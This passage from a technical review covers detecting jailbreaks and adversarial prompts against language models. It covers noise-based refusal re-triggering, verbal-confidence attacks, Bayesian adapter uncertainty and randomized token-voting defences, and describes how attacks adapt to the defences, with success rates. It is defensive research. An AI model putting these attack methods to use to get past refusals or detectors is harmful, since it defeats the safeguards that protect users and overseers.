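In *Re-Triggering Safeguards within LLMs for Jailbreak Detection*, Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026) present a detector that directly tests the choice between answering and refusing. They reason that a jailbreak usually starts as a request that the model refuses, and that the attacker refines it until the model answers. A small disturbance may therefore bring the refusal back. The argument for weight noise is much the same, except that here refusal is on the other side of the boundary.

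The detector adds noise to the embeddings of the prompt's last token and some randomly chosen tokens, then checks whether the model refuses. It repeats this up to a set number of times and flags the prompt if any attempt produces a refusal. It has to try different noise strengths because those that produce a refusal are scattered among others that have no effect, and very strong noise produces gibberish.

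The detector caught between 87% and 100% of successful jailbreaks from four kinds of attack on three open models, but only 52% to 68% from the strongest kind. It flagged at most 2% of ordinary prompts. Lin and colleagues also ran the strongest attack against the defended models so that it could adapt to the defence. The table shows how often this attack succeeded, using a joint success rate for models with the detector.

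| Model | No defence | Detector, attack not adapted | Detector, attack adapted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 75% | 26% | 33% |
| Llama-2-7B | 31% | 10% | 17% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60% | 29% | 30% |

Adapting to the defense helped the attacker less than it did against most of the image detectors. However, the attack was an existing one aimed at the defended model and was not designed around the noise search, whereas Carlini and Wagner designed theirs around dropout. The ordinary prompts were routine instructions, and borderline harmless prompts, on which the entropy trend failed, would be a much harder test of the false alarm rate.

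One finding by Lin and colleagues is discouraging for weight noise. When they added noise to the hidden layers instead of the embeddings, it had to be very strong, seldom produced a refusal, and worked less well in deeper layers. Liu and colleagues added their noise to the upper layers. The two kinds of noise aren't equivalent, because changing a bias affects every token while Lin and colleagues disturb only selected ones, but a noise level that helps detect false answers may do little to detect jailbreaks.

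### Stated confidence under attack

Users of a commercial model often can't see its probabilities, let alone add noise to its weights, but they can ask it to state its confidence as a percentage. Obadinma and Zhu (2025), in *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, tested how stable that number is, mainly on Llama-3-8B and GPT-3.5-turbo. Their attacks make small changes to the wording of a prompt, or add a reusable string of words to it, and keep the changes that lower the stated confidence.

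The attacks lowered average confidence by up to 30%. One attack, which replaces words in the question with synonyms, lowered confidence on 29% of questions, by an average of 18.5 points on those questions. It also changed 22% of the answers that had been right. Most of the common defences tested didn't help or made things worse.

Averaging confidence over several sampled answers didn't make it stable either. With Llama-3-8B on a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, an attack that substitutes, swaps and removes words lowered average confidence from 86.7 to 82.6 when the model reasoned through each question once. When the researchers averaged over several such answers, confidence fell from 87.8 to 77.0. In the single-answer case, the attack changed 86% of the answers that had been right, though average confidence fell by only 4.1 points.

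Ledda and colleagues call attacks like these under-confidence attacks. Obadinma and Zhu did not optimise for the opposite, high stated confidence in a wrong answer.

### The untested combination

No published study seems to have tested whether weight noise or Bayesian weights can detect adversarial prompts to a model that writes text, with or without adversarial training. *LightDefense* (2025) uses uncertainty to defend against jailbreaks, but estimates it by changing the prompt and the sampling temperature, not the weights.

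The tools for such a test exist. Developers often adapt a large model by training a small set of added weights, called a LoRA adapter, and leaving the rest fixed. One method described in *Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (2026) puts a bell curve with covariance $\Sigma$ around the trained adapter weights. If $J$ is the matrix of the logits' derivatives with respect to those weights, the logits for a given input are approximately Gaussian with covariance

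$$\Lambda = J\,\Sigma\,J^{\top}$$

For the linear model with independent noise on each weight, this reduces to the earlier variance, $\sigma^2\|x\|^2$. The method needs no retraining once the adapter exists, but it represents uncertainty only about the adapter, not about the billions of fixed weights that account for most of the model's abilities.

Bayesian adapters can also become less reliable on unfamiliar inputs. One such method, *Bayesian-LoRA* (2026), had a calibration error of 5.7% on questions like those it was trained on and between 11% and 20% on questions about computer science, engineering, law and health. Those questions were unfamiliar but not adversarial, and an attacker would look for inputs that make the error larger.

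Cheng and colleagues come closest to combining noise in training with noise at test time, but their noise hides parts of the prompt. They fine-tune a model to judge whether a prompt is harmful from a random selection of its tokens. At test time they take a vote over many selections, and abstain if it is too close. If the attacker has changed $r$ of $N$ tokens and each selection keeps $k$, the chance that a selection contains none of the changed ones is

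$$P_0 = \binom{N-r}{k}\Big/\binom{N}{k}$$

If 10 of 100 tokens have been changed, the chance that a random selection contains none of them is 33% when it keeps 10 tokens and about 0.06% when it keeps 50. Keeping fewer tokens is more likely to exclude all the changed ones, but it also hides most of the request, so the model needs the extra training. On Llama-3, the method cut the success rate of gradient-based attacks from 84.2% to 1.2%.

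Cheng and colleagues also offer a proof of safety, but the condition they state is too lenient. It requires the winning side's lead in the vote to exceed $1 - 2P_0$. Suppose $P_0$ is 0.5 and 60% of selections vote "harmful". The lead of 0.2 meets the condition, but an attacker who controls the votes of the other half of the selections could cut the 60% to 10%. To guarantee safety, the lead would have to exceed $2(1 - P_0)$.

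For text classifiers, Yin and colleagues used dropout uncertainty to choose examples for a simple form of adversarial training. They attacked a sentiment classifier, added the altered texts to its training data with their correct labels, and retrained it. Using all 11,199 texts cut the attack's success rate from 94.3% to 87.4%. Using only the quarter with high dropout variance and stable answers under masking cut it to 85.1%, with no loss of clean accuracy. They did not report whether their detector still worked on the retrained classifier.
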